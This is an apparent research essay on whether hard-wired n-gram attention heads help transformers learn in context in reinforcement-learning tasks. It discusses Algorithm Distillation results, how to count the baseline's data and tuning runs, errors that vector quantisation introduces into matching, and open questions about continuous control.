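| Environment | What the agent observes | What it must find | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
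| Dark Room | its coordinates on a 9×9 grid | an invisible goal | 20 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | its coordinates on a 9×9 grid | an invisible key, then an invisible door | 50 |
| Watermaze | colour images of 72×96 pixels | a hidden platform | 50 |

In the grid worlds, Algorithm Distillation did as well as RL², which had trained for a billion steps by interacting with the environment. In Watermaze, it came within 13% of RL²'s performance.

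Key-to-Door has 81 possible places for the key and 81 for the door, which makes 6,561 tasks. Models trained on 18 or fewer of them showed no in-context learning on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

### What a match retrieves

Grid worlds suit exact matching because observations repeat. Four episodes of Key-to-Door contain 200 steps on a grid of 81 cells, so the agent visits each cell two or three times on average. The agent also starts every episode from the same place in most of these environments.

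What the head retrieves depends on how the designer turns a step into tokens. Suppose the agent is in cell `A`, and on an earlier visit it went right and got a reward:

| Layout | Contents of a token | What follows an earlier `A` |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | one observation, action or reward | the action "right" |
| One token per step | the previous action, its reward and the current observation | "right", the reward, and the cell it led to |

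With separate tokens, the hidden state at the retrieved position can't contain the reward, because the reward comes later. The head retrieves the action the agent took in `A`, and other heads have to compute whether that action was good. The retrieved action is still useful for Algorithm Distillation, where the training target is the next action of a slowly changing policy, so the policy's last action in `A` is a good first guess.

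If each step is a single token, the head also retrieves the reward. But if it compares whole tokens, a match requires the agent to have arrived in `A` by the same action and with the same reward. Matching on the observation alone would loosen this requirement. An order of $k = 3$ also covers three steps, instead of the one step it covers when the observation, action and reward are separate tokens.

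Averaging can also hide which action led to a reward. If the agent once went right from `A` and got a reward, and once went left and got nothing, the average contains half of "right", half of "left" and half a reward. An earlier layer can prevent this by combining each action with its reward.

Key-to-Door also requires the agent to remember whether it has the key, because the coordinates don't show this and the right action in a given cell can depend on it. The key's reward appears in the history once per episode, so ten steps later, a match of two or three steps can't distinguish having the key from not having it. The model has to get this information through ordinary attention.

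Other evidence suggests that agents can learn to do more than look up earlier visits. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on 5×5 grid worlds and tree-shaped mazes to predict the optimal action, rather than the next action in a learning history. After seeing only a roundabout route to the reward, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of grid-world tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. The shortcuts often ran through cells that never appeared in the prompt, where an n-gram head would have found nothing to match. Fang and Rajan found that the model stores intermediate results at earlier positions in the prompt and reads them when choosing an action. A hard-wired n-gram head can't replace this kind of computation, though it might free up capacity for it.

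### How much data the heads save

Zisman and colleagues report that their models matched Algorithm Distillation, and sometimes beat it, in both grid worlds and environments with image observations. In Key-to-Door, they put the saving at up to 27 times fewer transitions. (A transition is one step of experience.)

The 27-fold saving depends heavily on how one counts the baseline's data. In one Key-to-Door experiment, Laskin and colleagues trained source agents on 2,048 tasks for 2,000 episodes each. At 50 steps per episode, that is 204.8 million transitions. But they kept only every tenth episode for the transformer, which leaves about 20.5 million. A 27-fold saving on the larger total means using about 7.6 million transitions, which would be only a 2.7-fold saving on the data used to train the transformer.

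The larger count includes the skipped episodes, so it measures how much experience the source agents must generate. The smaller one measures how much data the transformer needs in order to learn, which is the quantity the n-gram layer should affect. Skipping episodes also increases the improvement from one episode to the next, and Laskin and colleagues used it to get an agent that learns faster than its source. So I would give more weight to a comparison of the two architectures trained on the same reduced dataset than to the ratio of 27.

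If n-gram heads do reduce the training data that agents need, that would fit the RegBench results, where models with hard-wired heads seemed to need less data. With a small dataset, an ordinary transformer may overfit before it learns to match several tokens.

### How much tuning they save

The second claimed benefit of n-gram heads is lower sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. Algorithm Distillation does seem to need careful settings. For a harder Dark Room with a 17×17 grid and a single reward, Laskin and colleagues turned off attention dropout, raised the share of randomly masked inputs from 0.3 to 0.5 and added label smoothing, which discourages the model from giving any one action too high a probability.

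Comparing the best run of each method can hide this sensitivity, because a long enough search may rescue a fragile method. A better comparison asks how good the best result is likely to be after $m$ random settings. If a search has tried $N$ settings, with scores sorted as $v_1 \le \dots \le v_N$, the expected best of $m$ draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } m] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^m\right]$$

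Suppose one architecture works with 20% of settings and another with 2%. To have a 90% chance of finding a setting that works, you would need 11 runs with the first and 114 with the second, even if their best runs scored the same. For a fair comparison, both searches must cover the same ranges, and the n-gram model's total must include the runs used to tune its own settings, such as the order and the layer's position.

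An n-gram layer added to Algorithm Distillation should look for matches in the original sequence, because training hides 30% of the input tokens at random. If the layer compared the masked inputs, it would find a true match only when both copies of every token were left unmasked. That happens 49% of the time for a match of one token, 24% for two and 12% for three. The layer would also find false matches, because masked tokens look identical.

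### Turn images into codes

Two images of the same place are rarely identical in every pixel, so exact matching needs a cruder description. Zisman and colleagues use vector quantisation. An encoder turns parts of the image into vectors, and each vector $z$ gets the number of the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook:

$$c(z) = \arg\min_{m} \lVert z - e_m \rVert$$

Each image becomes a 4×4 grid of such codes. Two images count as the same only if all sixteen codes agree.

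Take a small codebook in which code 7 stands for the vector (0, 0) and code 12 for (1, 0). Any vector whose first coordinate is below 0.5 gets code 7, and any above it gets code 12. Three frames have the same codes in fifteen of their sixteen cells and differ only in the last one:

| Frame | Place | Vector in the last cell | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | first corridor | (0.20, 0.10) | 7 |
| Q | second corridor | (0.45, 0.10) | 7 |
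| R | second corridor, seen from a slightly different angle | (0.55, 0.10) | 12 |

P and Q get the same codes although they show different places, so they produce a false match. Q and R show the same place and are closer to each other than Q is to P, but the boundary falls between them, so the layer misses a true match.

Now suppose the agent sees Q. It has seen R twice and correctly went left both times, and it has seen P once and went right. With perfect recognition, an order-1 head would retrieve "left" from both visits to R. With these codes, it finds only P and retrieves "right", and the error isn't visible in the average.

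Matching more frames solves only half of this problem. If the agent came to the two corridors from different rooms, an order-2 match rejects P because the frames before it differ. But it can't recover R, and each additional frame adds another chance for a code to change. Suppose each of the sixteen codes has a 2% chance of changing between two views of the same place, independently of the others. One frame then matches 72% of the time, two frames in a row 52% and three 38%. At 5% per code, even a single frame matches only 44% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, since turning the camera shifts the whole image, but the trend would be similar.

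A larger codebook makes false matches rarer but missed matches more common. In a simulator, the agent's true position is known, so you can measure both errors by counting how many of the layer's matches come from the same place and how many returns to the same place the layer detects. It's worth doing this before training the agent, since a poor score could come from these errors rather than from the n-gram heads.

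The position can also show when the codes aren't causing the problem. Even a perfect encoder can't distinguish two identical blank walls, so only a longer match or other information can separate them. However, an encoder trained to reconstruct whole images may represent the walls accurately but blur small objects, such as a key that covers a few pixels, even though the key matters much more for what to do next.

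### Continuous control

Zisman and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are simple and that they did not test inputs such as a robot's joint angles and velocities. These values are continuous, so they almost never repeat exactly. Rounding them into bins again creates the boundary problem, where similar values can land in different bins. If a pose has ten readings, each with a 5% chance of landing in a different bin when the pose repeats, the whole pose matches 60% of the time, and three poses in a row match only 21% of the time.

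No test published since 2025 seems to fill this gap directly. The nearest large experiment is in *Vintix II*, by Polubarov, Lyubaykin, Zisman and colleagues (2026). They note that earlier in-context methods had mostly worked in single-domain, grid-like settings. They trained a 928-million-parameter model on 209 continuous-control tasks from ten domains, including robotic manipulation and driving. When given demonstrations of unseen tasks, the model reached 102% of the demonstrator's score in the driving domain and at least 75% in three others.

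But this model has no n-gram layer, and one would be of little use given how the model is trained. It follows the Decision Pre-Trained Transformer, which learns to predict an expert's action from a set of transitions in random order, without position encodings. Shuffling the transitions destroys the sequences that an order-2 head would match, though matching a single transition would still make sense. With this model, Polubarov and colleagues beat their earlier one, which used Algorithm Distillation, by 63 percentage points on a set of unseen manipulation tasks. The gain shows that in-context agents can make progress without sequence information, but not that such information is useless, because they also changed the training method and used about three times as much data.

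Better discrete codes might let n-gram heads find matches in robot data. The planner in *In‑Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses short segments of continuous observations and actions into discrete codes using residual quantisation, in which the first code gives a rough approximation and later codes describe the remaining error. An n-gram head could match on the first code alone and ignore small differences. Luo and colleagues use the codes for planning, and nobody seems to have tried matching them with an n-gram head.

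*Lngram* applies n-gram lookup to a robot model, using codes learned from its hidden states. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it raised the average success rate from 98.25% to 98.50%. The high baseline left little room for improvement, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. The module also retrieves vectors stored during training, so even a large gain would not have shown that a robot can learn from earlier attempts in its prompt.
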